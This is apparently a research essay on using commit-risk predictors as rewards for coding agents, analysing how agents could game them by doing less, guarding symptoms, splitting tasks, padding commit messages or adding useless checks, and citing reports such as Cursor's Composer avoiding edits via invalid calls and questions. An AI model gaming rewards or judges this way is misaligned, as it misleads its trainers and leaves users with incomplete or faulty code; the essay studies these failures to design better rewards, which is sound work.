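This fix works only within a task, so an agent that can influence what counts as a task can still split its work. With the first predictor, a task of 200 lines has a risk of 0.31. An agent that did half of the work and left the rest for a follow-up task would score 0.31 on each task instead of 0.40 on the whole, although the two risks would sum to 0.61. The trainer would then have to choose between the mean and the sum again, this time across tasks. In most training runs the trainer sets the tasks in advance, which prevents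 this kind of splitting. It becomes possible again when agents work for long periods and create their own tickets, unless the trainer counts follow-up work as part of the task that made it necessary.

Scoring the task-level diff doesn't help if part of the task is never done. Any predictor whose risk score rises with the size of a change gives an unfinished change a lower risk, and therefore a higher reward, than a finished one. The trainer then needs tests or another check of completeness to make the agent finish the task.

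## How an agent can lower its risk score by touching fewer files or doing less

A score for the whole task still falls when the agent changes less of the code. The four measures of spread that Kamei and colleagues used (subsystems, directories, files and entropy) are all lowest when a change touches a single file. A mechanical update that alters one line in each of ten files has the highest possible entropy.

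Most of the history measures also favor local edits. Adding a file to a change can raise, but never lower, the number of developers who have worked on the touched files and the number of earlier commits that last changed them. AGE is an exception because it is an average, so adding a file that hasn't changed in years would improve it. Earlier studies support using these inputs. Mockus and Weiss found that failures became more likely as a change touched more subsystems, and Graves and colleagues found that a module's expected number of faults is proportional to how often people have changed it, as Purushothaman and Perry report in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*. But rewarding a policy for low values would give it an incentive to keep its edits local even when the task requires wider changes.

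### Narrow substitutes for a full fix

Coding agents already replace broad changes with narrower ones, even without a reward for low risk. One way they do this is by guarding against a symptom instead of fixing its cause. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids the usual forms of this: catching and ignoring exceptions, clamping outputs to hide a bad computation, and special-casing the failing example. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. On twelve tasks, every agent failed even though the correct patch changed at most ten lines in one file. In ten of those tasks, the best agents patched a symptom or misjudged the scope of the fix.

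A symptom patch can also be broader than the correct fix. In one of the twelve tasks, saving and reloading a figure in the plotting library matplotlib doubled its resolution on some screens. The correct fix was three lines that saved the original value. The best agent instead edited four files of display code, so a score that penalizes spread across files would have favored the correct fix.

Agents also repair only some of the affected code. *PAGENT* (2025) describes two agents that corrected a matrix check in the mathematics library SymPy but left the same error in a sibling function. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), three of four agents made the same incomplete fix to the astronomy library Astropy. They converted the input at the start of a function but didn't update the code that depended on it. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, has a failure category for such partial fixes.

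An agent can also avoid editing a shared file by copying the function it needs to change into the file it is already working on and altering the copy. The original function and its callers stay the same. Copying adds lines, so a predictor that relies mostly on lines added would discourage it, but one that gives more weight to how widely a change is spread across files and to the files' history could encourage it.

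In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of five tasks in the same repository. By their measure, 13.8% of the chains contained a re-implemented function after the first task and 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. The increase doesn't show that agents became more likely to re-implement functions, because the measure is cumulative and a constant 13.8% chance per task would produce about 52% after five. Every combination of model and agent software opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions it had written before but called at most 86.4% of them, so the agents weren't simply overlooking their earlier work. Reviewers may not correct this, since *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote more redundant code than human developers, but the agents' pull requests drew less negative reactions.

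A commit-risk reward would also discourage writing tests. A new test usually goes into a separate file, often in another directory, so it raises the line count and most measures of spread. The trainer can prevent this by removing test files from the diff before scoring it. It is harder to keep the agent from avoiding files that many developers have changed recently. Any repair to such a file starts with a higher predicted risk, so the agent would have less incentive to fix the code that most often needs it. Both effects follow from the definitions of the measures, but no experiment has tested them.

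### A faulty parser with six callers

Suppose a shared function reads amounts of money from text and returns 0 when a field is empty. Its callers, in six other files, get the same value for a missing amount as for a real zero. A user reports the problem in the caller that exports invoices.

The full fix makes the parser return a distinct value for "missing" and updates all six callers to handle it. It changes 16 lines in the parser and four in each caller. The narrow fix is a four-line guard in the invoice export that checks for an empty field before calling the parser. It resolves the user's complaint but leaves the other five callers broken. The risk scores below are illustrative.

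| Patch | Files touched | Lines changed | Entropy | Callers still broken | Risk score $p$ | Reward $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard in one caller | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Full fix | 7 | 40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If the reward is minus the risk, the best policy is to make no edit, because an empty diff cannot introduce a defect and so has the lowest possible risk, zero. A real predictor may give an empty diff a small positive score, but that score can still be the lowest available. The first size-only predictor in the previous section would give it 0.018, which is below the score of any actual change. Using a reward of $1 - p$ instead of $-p$ doesn't help, because it adds 1 to the reward for every diff, including the empty one.

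A more accurate predictor would still rate the guard as less risky than the full fix, because the five other callers were broken before the agent started. The guard may well introduce no defects, in which case its low score is correct. Better labels would not help either, because when someone repairs the parser, SZZ will trace the defect to earlier changes to the parser rather than to the guard. The score therefore measures only the harm a change introduces, while the true objective also includes the harm it leaves in place.

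### Paying only when the tests pass

The obvious fix is to reward the agent only when it finishes the task. Suppose the reward is $1 - 0.5p$ when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes no edit then fails the test for the reported bug and gets 0, while any patch that passes all the tests gets at least 0.5.

Which fix earns more then depends on the tests. If they cover all six callers, the guard fails and earns 0, while the full fix earns 0.80. If they cover only the invoice export, both patches pass, and the guard earns more than the full fix, at 0.95.

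Let $c$ be the share of such tasks on which the tests expose the guard. The guard then earns $0.95(1-c)$ on average, so the full fix pays better only if $c$ is above about 0.16. With a general weight $\lambda$ in place of 0.5, and risks $p_F$ for the full fix and $p_G$ for the guard, the threshold is

$$c > \frac{\lambda\,(p_F - p_G)}{1 - \lambda\,p_G}.$$

Lowering the weight to 0.1 brings the threshold down to 3%. This assumes that the full fix always passes. A seven-file change can go wrong in more places, and if only 80% of attempts succeed, the threshold at the original weight rises to about 33%. The averages also assume that the agent can't tell which tasks have thorough tests. If it can, it will get more reward by using the guard wherever the tests are weak.

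Existing tests often miss such differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all of the developers' tests and still be wrong. In one case from *SWE-ABS* (2026), an agent fixed the constructor of a SymPy class but not the helper methods that also create objects. The patch passed the original tests, which covered the common constructors, and failed only after the researchers added tests for subclasses.

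In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers corrected a false claim in an agent's reasoning and let the agent continue from there. In 162 replays (89%), the new patch fixed the defect linked to the claim, but only 34 replays passed more tests than before, partly because the tests did not exercise the repaired behavior. A reward based on those tests would not have increased for most of the repairs, and a risk score might have penalized the added lines.

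Partial credit for tests can bring back the incentive to do nothing. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to make smaller edits to functions in the Rust language. The execution part of their reward gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests that did not. They multiply this by

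$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h},$$

where $D_m$ is roughly the number of characters changed times the number of lines changed, and $D_h$ is the same quantity for the developer's own edit. An unchanged function that still builds keeps all its old passes and earns about 0.60. A perfect edit of the developer's size earns 0.75. A perfect edit with about 41% more changed characters and lines has twice the developer's $D$, and earns only about 0.60, no more than doing nothing.

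Training roughly halved the size of the edits. It also raised the share of edits that passed every test on code written by each of four other models, for example from 12.4% to 20.9% on code by Claude Haiku 4.5. The share fell on code that Olmo3 itself had written. The trained model also returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the reward for small edits, which makes the model more likely to leave code alone when it can't complete the task. Where the original model succeeded and the trained one failed, the trained model had often renamed an identifier without updating it throughout the function, much as an agent might fix a parser without updating its callers.

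### Comparing solutions to the same task

Some tasks need changes in seven files, and a trainer who compares risk scores across tasks would penalize the agent for attempting them. Comparing scores only among solutions to the same task removes this penalty. *QiMeng-PRepair* does so with edit size. For each correct repair $i$ of a bug, the reward is

$$1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{s}\right),$$

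where $x_i$ is the size of the edit, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the correct repairs of that bug, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the penalty between 0 and $\beta$. A stronger penalty cost some accuracy. With the other settings unchanged, the pass rate on Python repairs was 91.2% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 88.8% at $\beta = 0.25$, compared with 89.8% for a reward based only on correctness.

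This comparison does not help with the parser, because the guard and the full fix solve the same task. If a trainer replaced edit size with the risk score, and half of the passing attempts were guards, the guards would get a reward of 0.987 and the full fixes 0.963 at $\beta = 0.05$.

The training algorithm can enlarge even this small gap. *QiMeng-PRepair* and *CROCODIL* both build on GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task. GRPO's original form divides the differences by their standard deviation. When every attempt passes, the rewards differ only in risk, and the division cancels the weight $\beta$. The guards then get an advantage of +1 and the full fixes −1, however small $\beta$ is. A small $\beta$ keeps the preference for guards small only in groups where some attempts fail.

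A trainer who has a reference solution could stop paying for risk below the reference's own score $p_{\text{ref}}$, with a reward of

$$1 - 0.5\,\max(0,\; p - p_{\text{ref}})$$

for patches that pass. If the developer's fix scored 0.4, the guard and the full fix would both earn 1, and the tests alone would decide between them. The reward would still penalize patches riskier than the developer's. This is only an inference from the arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues scale their penalty by the size of the developer's edit, and Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, subtract the size of a known minimal fix, but both rewards still pay more for edits smaller than the reference.

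### How Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits

A deployed system has learned to avoid work in this way. In 2026 Jackson and colleagues described two incidents in the training of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and repeats the cycle, as often as every five hours. The rewards did not involve a defect predictor.

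The first incident involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second incident, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Editing rates fell, and would have kept falling steeply without intervention. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior.

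Both incidents resemble the no-edit optimum. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores -1 and a question scores 0, the agent does better by asking whenever its edit is less than 50% likely to succeed. Giving 0 for failed tests and a positive reward for passing ones removes this incentive, but only if the trainer counts every attempt. Dropping attempts that time out, crash or end without a diff would recreate the first incident.

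Cursor also had users who wanted finished work and noticed when they didn't get it. Simulated training has no such check, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats there just gets a higher score.

### How often small changes cause defects

Evidence supports the preference for small changes. In *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, Purushothaman and Perry (2005) analyzed the history of a telephone switch's software. They found that a one-line change had less than a 4% chance of introducing a fault and that deletions of up to ten lines caused none. In an earlier version of the study, which covers one subsystem of about two million lines, they put the chance at 2% for inserting a line, nearly 5% for modifying one, and nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. Fitting the previous section's size formula to the one-line and 500-line figures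 gives $b$ of roughly 0.6, which is consistent with the expectation that risk grows more slowly than size.

These rates do not compare a narrow and a full fix for the same problem. Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines, so the guard in the parser example would count as a success whatever happened to the other five callers. They also treated the edits to each file as a separate change, so the full fix would count as seven changes, six of them only four lines long.

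They also report that nearly 40% of fault fixes led to further faults. That figure appears to come from fixes whose lines someone later changed again, so the share among all fixes is probably lower. Some of these fixes may have been incomplete first attempts.

Newer studies add little about how defect rates vary with commit size. *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) found that one-line commits made up 6% to 8% of all commits in four large projects, but it did not measure how often they introduced defects. *The Need for a Fine-grained approach in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) describes a bug fix to the project tracker Trac that added 14 lines and deleted 13 in a single file. The fix introduced another defect, which reached stable releases.

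For many bugs, though, the narrow edit is better. Zhu and colleagues injected one or two small faults into each of 400 Python functions, so they knew the minimal fix, which never touched more than two lines. Most current models changed far more. In one case that needed only a one-line change, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines of input checks and other processing that no test required. The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model with a reward for repairs that passed the tests and stayed close to the minimal size. It repaired 78.2% of functions with unfamiliar kinds of fault, compared with 73.5% for a model rewarded only for correctness, and its edits were much smaller. But every fault in this experiment had a local fix, so a small edit was usually correct, and even a model rewarded only for edit size repaired 77.5%.

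Unneeded changes cause failures on real issues too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* attributes 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty changes beyond the needed fix.

The guard could even be the right fix. The other five callers may have been written to treat an empty field as zero, in which case changing the parser would risk breaking them for no benefit. The guard's diff, the file history and the author are the same whether or not the other callers are broken, so a predictor that uses only those inputs must give the guard the same score in both cases. The trainer therefore needs tests or a reviewer to check the other callers.

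## How an agent can imitate the look of low-risk commits

An agent can also lower its risk score without changing what its code does. Most newer predictors take the diff, the commit message or both as text, and learn which words and patterns distinguished commits that later turned out to be defective. Some of these patterns only indicate careful work and don't themselves prevent defects. If the careful programmers in a project also write tidy commit messages, a predictor may learn to treat a tidy message as evidence of low risk. An agent can then lower its score by writing tidy messages, even if it codes no more carefully.

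### Text the agent controls

The simplest text predictors count words. *CCT5* (2023) describes the idea behind them, which is that code tokens common in past defect-inducing changes are likely to cause defects again. *Graph-Based Machine Learning Improves Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) lists work from 2016 in which Barnett and colleagues scored commit messages with a spam filter. A basic Bayesian filter computes

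$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{w}\ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{defective})}{P(w\mid\text{clean})},$$

where $p_0$ is the share of defective commits and the sum runs over the words $w$ in the message. A word that is twice as common in clean commits as in defective ones halves the odds. If a commit has a risk of 0.40, adding three such words to its message brings the risk down to 0.08. Neural predictors combine words in less transparent ways, but a policy doesn't need to know the rule, because training reinforces whatever wording happened to score well.

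The agent also writes the comments, log statements and tests. If commits that add null checks were usually clean in a project's history, adding a check on a value that can never be null could lower the risk score. A predictor that associates tests with safe commits might also lower it for a test that asserts nothing. Commit messages can be false as well as padded. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting messages that misdescribe their diffs, gives the examples of an incomplete fix presented as a fix and a harmful new dependency presented as a routine update. That any of these would lower the score is an inference from how predictors learn.

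The predictor that Kurup and colleagues built for Prime Video has no author or history inputs, but an agent could still imitate low-risk commits through its other features. Some of these count style violations, many of which an automatic formatter can remove without changing behavior. Another is the type of change, such as corrective or preventive, which a language model infers from the commit message. The style and type features alone gave an F1 of 0.743. The predictor also averages its counts over the files in a commit. If a commit has 12 style violations in its only file, adding trivial edits to two files with no violations would lower the average from 12 to 4.

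A trainer might use a general language model as the scorer instead. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge one right and one wrong solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages. Inserting the comment "correct code" at the top made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept 15 to 19 percentage points more of the wrong solutions in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. It also accepted more of the right solutions, by about the same amount. Random variable names also led this model to accept more wrong code. Asking the models to write test cases first did not remove the biases.

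Text in the judge's instructions has similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a GPT-based judge had to choose the better of two candidate tests, and distracting text in the prompt cut its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. A policy doesn't write the judge's instructions, but its diff reaches the judge in the same prompt. Both studies used older models, and current ones may resist cues this crude.

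Some policies have found such weaknesses during training. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a language model checked part of an agent's output. The agent learned to fill its output with strings of increasingly complex code, and the judge began to pass wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that judges that only inspect a web page's source code can be exploited through length, while a judge that operates the page in a browser resists this.

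### Author experience when the author is an agent

The author-experience measures need separate treatment, because an agent has no career for them to describe. If the trainer fixes them at the start of a task, as task-level scoring requires, they are the same for every attempt. In a logistic regression they then add a constant $c$ to the log-odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+f)}},$$

where $f$ is the contribution of everything else. The constant can't change which of two attempts has the lower score, but it does change the size of the difference. Suppose two patches have risks of 0.40 and 0.20. If a long commit history divides the odds by ten, the risks become 0.063 and 0.024, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. The score would then have much less influence on a reward that also includes tests, for no reason connected with the patches.

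A trainer could replace experience with the defect rate of agents in general. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers revert Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a slightly lower share of bug-inducing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's. Neither comparison shows that an agent would do better on the same task, since agents may get easier work. The rate would also be constant within a training run, so it could not help the policy choose between patches.

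Agent commits still look different from human ones after the author's name is removed. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) studied 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and found a median message length of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. With the signatures that identify agents masked, its detectors still distinguished agent commits from human ones with an AUC of up to 0.859, mostly from message length and change size. With the code change alone, the AUC was 0.716. A predictor fitted to human commits would therefore receive messages unlike most of those it learned from, even before the policy started to adapt them.

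### The ReDef experiments

The most direct evidence on whether predictors use more than surface cues comes from ReDef, a dataset that Nam and colleagues built from 22 C and C++ projects. It contains 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes, each confined to a single function. The defective changes are commits that developers later reverted. For a change to count as clean, someone had to have revised the function afterwards, and the messages of up to five later commits to it had to contain no words such as "regression". GPT-4o then screened every candidate three times, and one vote against a candidate excluded it. Two of the researchers audited 100 defective labels and judged 92 correct, five ambiguous and three wrong. They did not audit the clean labels.

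Nam and colleagues fine-tuned four code models to classify the changes without using commit messages, and tested them on each project's most recent commits. CodeBERT, the smallest at 125 million parameters, had the best average F1, 0.397. This is a weak result, because 23.6% of the changes are defective and flagging every change would give an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT's flags are still somewhat informative, since 31% of the changes it flagged were defective.

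They then distorted the description of each change to see whether accuracy would fall. In their example, a fix replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);` so that the program no longer crashes when the pointer `p` is null. Swapping the added and deleted lines removes the check and brings the crash back. A model that had learned why the original change is safe should give the reversed one a higher risk.

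| Perturbation | What happens to the null-pointer fix | When applied | CodeBERT F1 | Qwen2.5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious markers | Tags for changed lines move to random lines of the new function | Training and test | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Swapped snapshots | The function with the check appears as the old version, in half of cases | Test only | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
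| Reversed tags | The line with the check carries the tag for a deletion, in all cases | Test only | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Swapped blocks | The line with the check appears under the heading for deleted lines, in half of cases | Training and test | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

F1 never fell by more than 0.0126. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns, such as which tokens occur, and that they appear robust only because they are insensitive to what the change does.

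The four tests do not support this equally well. Two of them also distorted the training data, so those models had no reliable information about direction to learn from. Their stable F1 shows that a model can do as well without this information, not that a model trained with it ignores it. The snapshot test has another weakness, because two versions of each function had to fit in the model's input. Most of the models accept only 512 tokens, and between 48% and 65% of the functions exceed that limit on their own. Where the edit fell outside the part that fit, the two versions in the input were identical, so swapping them changed nothing.

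Reversing the tags is the cleanest test because it affected every test case and left training alone. CodeBERT's precision barely changed, from 0.308 to 0.307. Qwen2.5's fell from 0.258 to 0.243. Random flagging would achieve 0.236, so Qwen2.5 lost about two thirds of its small advantage over chance. This larger model, with seven billion parameters, may therefore have used direction to some extent, while CodeBERT apparently did not.

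### What this means for a reward

A scorer that can't tell a fix from its reversal can't teach a policy the difference. To see why, let $\bar d$ be the change $d$ with its added and deleted lines exchanged. Any score $s$ can then be written as

$$s(d) = \tfrac12\bigl[s(d)+s(\bar d)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[s(d)-s(\bar d)\bigr].$$

The first term is the same for a change and its reversal, so only the second can favor the fix. If the second term is always zero, adding the null check and removing it earn the same reward, and the policy can learn the difference only from tests that pass a null pointer, if there are any. The first term could still reflect which code is risky to change, so training on such a score might teach the agent to avoid difficult code without teaching it to improve code.

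It is less certain that real predictors have this defect. F1 depends only on how many changes of each class a model flags, not which ones. If a reversal pushed fifty clean changes over the threshold and fifty other clean changes below it, F1 would stay the same even though a hundred classifications had changed. F1 also stays the same when scores change a lot without crossing the threshold.

The makeup of the data limits how much such cancellation could hide. By GPT-4o's classification, 6,524 of the clean changes repair a bug and 1,795 of the defective ones introduce a bug into sound code. Together these make up 62% of ReDef, and reversing them should usually turn a safe change into a dangerous one or the other way round. A model strongly sensitive to the direction of a change would have flagged many of the reversed repairs, and its F1 would have dropped sharply. The results are therefore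 evidence against such strong sensitivity in CodeBERT, but they do not show that its score for each change stayed the same. Showing that would require comparing each change's score with the score of its reversal.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

Research on security flaws comes closer to such a comparison, because it often tests a model on the same function before and after a fix. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier work by Risse and Böhme showed that leading detectors fit features unrelated to the flaw and couldn't tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

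Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, tested detectors on 432 such pairs from the Linux kernel. In 45% of them, the fix changed only one or two lines. A detector built on CodeBERT labeled both versions correctly in 4.9% of the pairs and called both vulnerable in 87.5%. On average, its confidence that a function was vulnerable was only 0.0035 higher for the flawed version than for the repaired one. It reversed the two labels in just 1.4% of pairs, so the average is probably not small because large differences canceled out. A reward based on this detector would give almost no reward for most of the repairs. However, these detectors receive a whole function, while a commit-risk predictor usually receives the diff.

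Larger models do better but are still unreliable. GPT-4o, with access to notes on past vulnerabilities, labeled both versions correctly in 29.2% of a different sample of kernel pairs. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions. *TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1 on pairs, but the best model there was right about only 69.5% of single functions, so the paired task was probably much easier, perhaps because the model could compare the two versions.

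### Rewrites that leave behavior unchanged

If a scorer depends on surface cues, rewriting code without changing its behavior should change its score. Yefet and colleagues used such rewrites as an attack in 2020, misleading code models with variable names, and Henkel and colleagues studied them more generally in 2022. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four simple rewrites, such as negating a condition and swapping its branches, and most detectors became less accurate.

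The effect persists in much newer models. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) extracted 21 common kinds of edit from real commit histories, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. It applied these edits to C and C++ projects with a known vulnerability and checked that the tests still passed and the flaw remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the flaw and produce an input that triggered it. The table compares these natural edits with six artificial rewrites.

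| Version of the code | Success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| `if-else` turned into `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3% |
| Natural edits (average of 21) | 36.8% |
| Loops turned into recursion | 31.6% |
| Identifiers renamed | 23.3% |

Four times the usual budget did not restore the original success rate. In one pair of real commits to a networking library, a developer had moved two function calls into a helper. The agent found the flaw in the code as it stood before this edit, but not in the edited version.

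Part of the drop may come from how Zhu and colleagues chose their tasks. They kept only tasks that the same model had already solved in their original form, so almost any substantial rewrite would probably make some of them harder. Applying four of the edits in reverse also lowered success, which fits this explanation. The tasks also required finding a flaw and triggering it, which is harder than assigning a risk score. Still, the arrangement of the code clearly affects whether a current model finds the same fault.

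Training could therefore teach the agent to arrange faulty code so that the judge misses the flaws. Not every rewrite would help the agent, though. *LLMxCPG* (2025) found that rewrites lowered its detector's precision on one dataset and raised its recall, so the detector missed fewer flaws.

### Removing, normalizing and pairing the input

The trainer can remove the inputs that are easiest to imitate. Removing the author and history fields should reduce the predictor's performance little if Kurup and colleagues' results hold up, since their predictor uses neither. Removing the commit message reduces performance more. *A study on the impact of pre-trained model on Just-In-Time defect prediction* (2023) found that accuracy, precision and F1 all fell without it, though the code contributed most to detecting defects. Kurup and colleagues cite an experiment in which DeepJIT kept 85% to 90% of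 its performance with code alone, but this may be weak evidence, since DeepJIT's published code input was effectively a count of files.

The trainer can also normalize the code before scoring it, by deleting comments and running a formatter on every patch. This removes the "correct code" trick completely. It would also make many of Prime Video's style counts useless, but leaving out style and change type together lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.832. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a large model would lose little from reformatting or missing comments. Replacing all names with neutral ones would probably do far more harm, given how much renaming lowered its success rate.

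Normalization works less well against changes in structure. Zhu and colleagues told the agent which transformation they had applied and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. This recovered 25.9 percentage points of the agent's success rate on the artificial rewrites but only 3.5 on the natural edits. A helper function is ordinary code with no standard form that a program could return it to.

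A third repair is to train the scorer on pairs, so that it has to distinguish a flawed function from its corrected version. Lu and colleagues penalized the model for representing the two versions similarly, and gave these pairs twice the weight of random pairs. The share of pairs in which the model labeled both versions correctly rose from 4.9% to 32.6%, and the average difference in confidence rose from 0.0035 to 0.184. Ordinary accuracy rose from 51.7% to 60.3%. Giving the pairs four times the weight of random pairs undid much of the gain.

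The improvement carried over poorly to new flaws. On 111 pairs from vulnerabilities published more than a year after the training data, the model labeled both versions correctly in 16.2% of cases and reversed the labels in 10.8%. When it distinguished the two versions, it was right only about 60% of the time. It also missed simple cases. One fix added a missing null check after a memory allocation, and the model scored the flawed version 0.9981 and the repaired one 0.9988. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often the model flags ordinary functions as flawed, and these make up most of what a coding agent writes.

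For commits, every recorded bug fix could supply a training pair of the fix and its reversal, since swapping the fix's added and deleted lines produces a change that puts the bug back. No one appears to have trained a commit-risk predictor this way. Many fixes add a check and their reversals delete one, so a model could separate the pairs by learning that added checks are safe. A policy could then lower its risk score by adding checks that do nothing. To prevent this, the training data would also need changes that add useless checks, labeled as no safer than the same changes without them.

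## What experiments on learned rewards show about optimizing too far

A predictor's inputs show how an agent could lower its risk score without writing safer code, but not how much training it takes before this gaming cancels out the real improvement. No one has measured this for a commit-risk score, but researchers have measured it for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers to a prompt a person will prefer. Developers use these models as proxy rewards to train chatbots. Overoptimization means training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the true objective.

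### A large model in place of human raters

Finding where quality starts to fall requires true ratings of many answers at many stages of optimization, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

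They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

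Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimized policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the same probability for the starting policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Let $u$ be an answer's rank among the starting policy's answers, so that $u = 0.9$ means a higher proxy score than 90% of them. A single random answer has a uniform rank, with density 1, while the best of n has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no two answers tie, then

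$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000, it is 5.9 nats, and even 60,000 samples move the policy only 10 nats.

The formula overstates the distance when the policy can produce only a few distinct answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off as the number of samples grows. An agent that can produce only four different patches for a bug, all equally likely, cannot move more than ln 4 (about 1.4 nats) from its starting policy, however many patches it samples.

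### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold scores well. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain over the starting policy was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the gain in gold score, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Each method has its own values, which depend on the proxy's size and training data.

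The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, and the gain there is one standard deviation. Sixteen samples achieve 90% of that gain. The curve returns to zero only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, so best-of-n would hardly ever do net harm with a proxy this good.

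For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so a trainer who saw only the proxy score would not have noticed the decline. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which means the gold score peaked higher and after more optimization. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help.

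Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. The regressional form cannot explain the downturn, because independent, normally distributed noise only slows the improvement. By the same reasoning, random labeling errors would make a commit-risk reward less useful, but a decline would need another cause, such as commits unlike any in the project's history.

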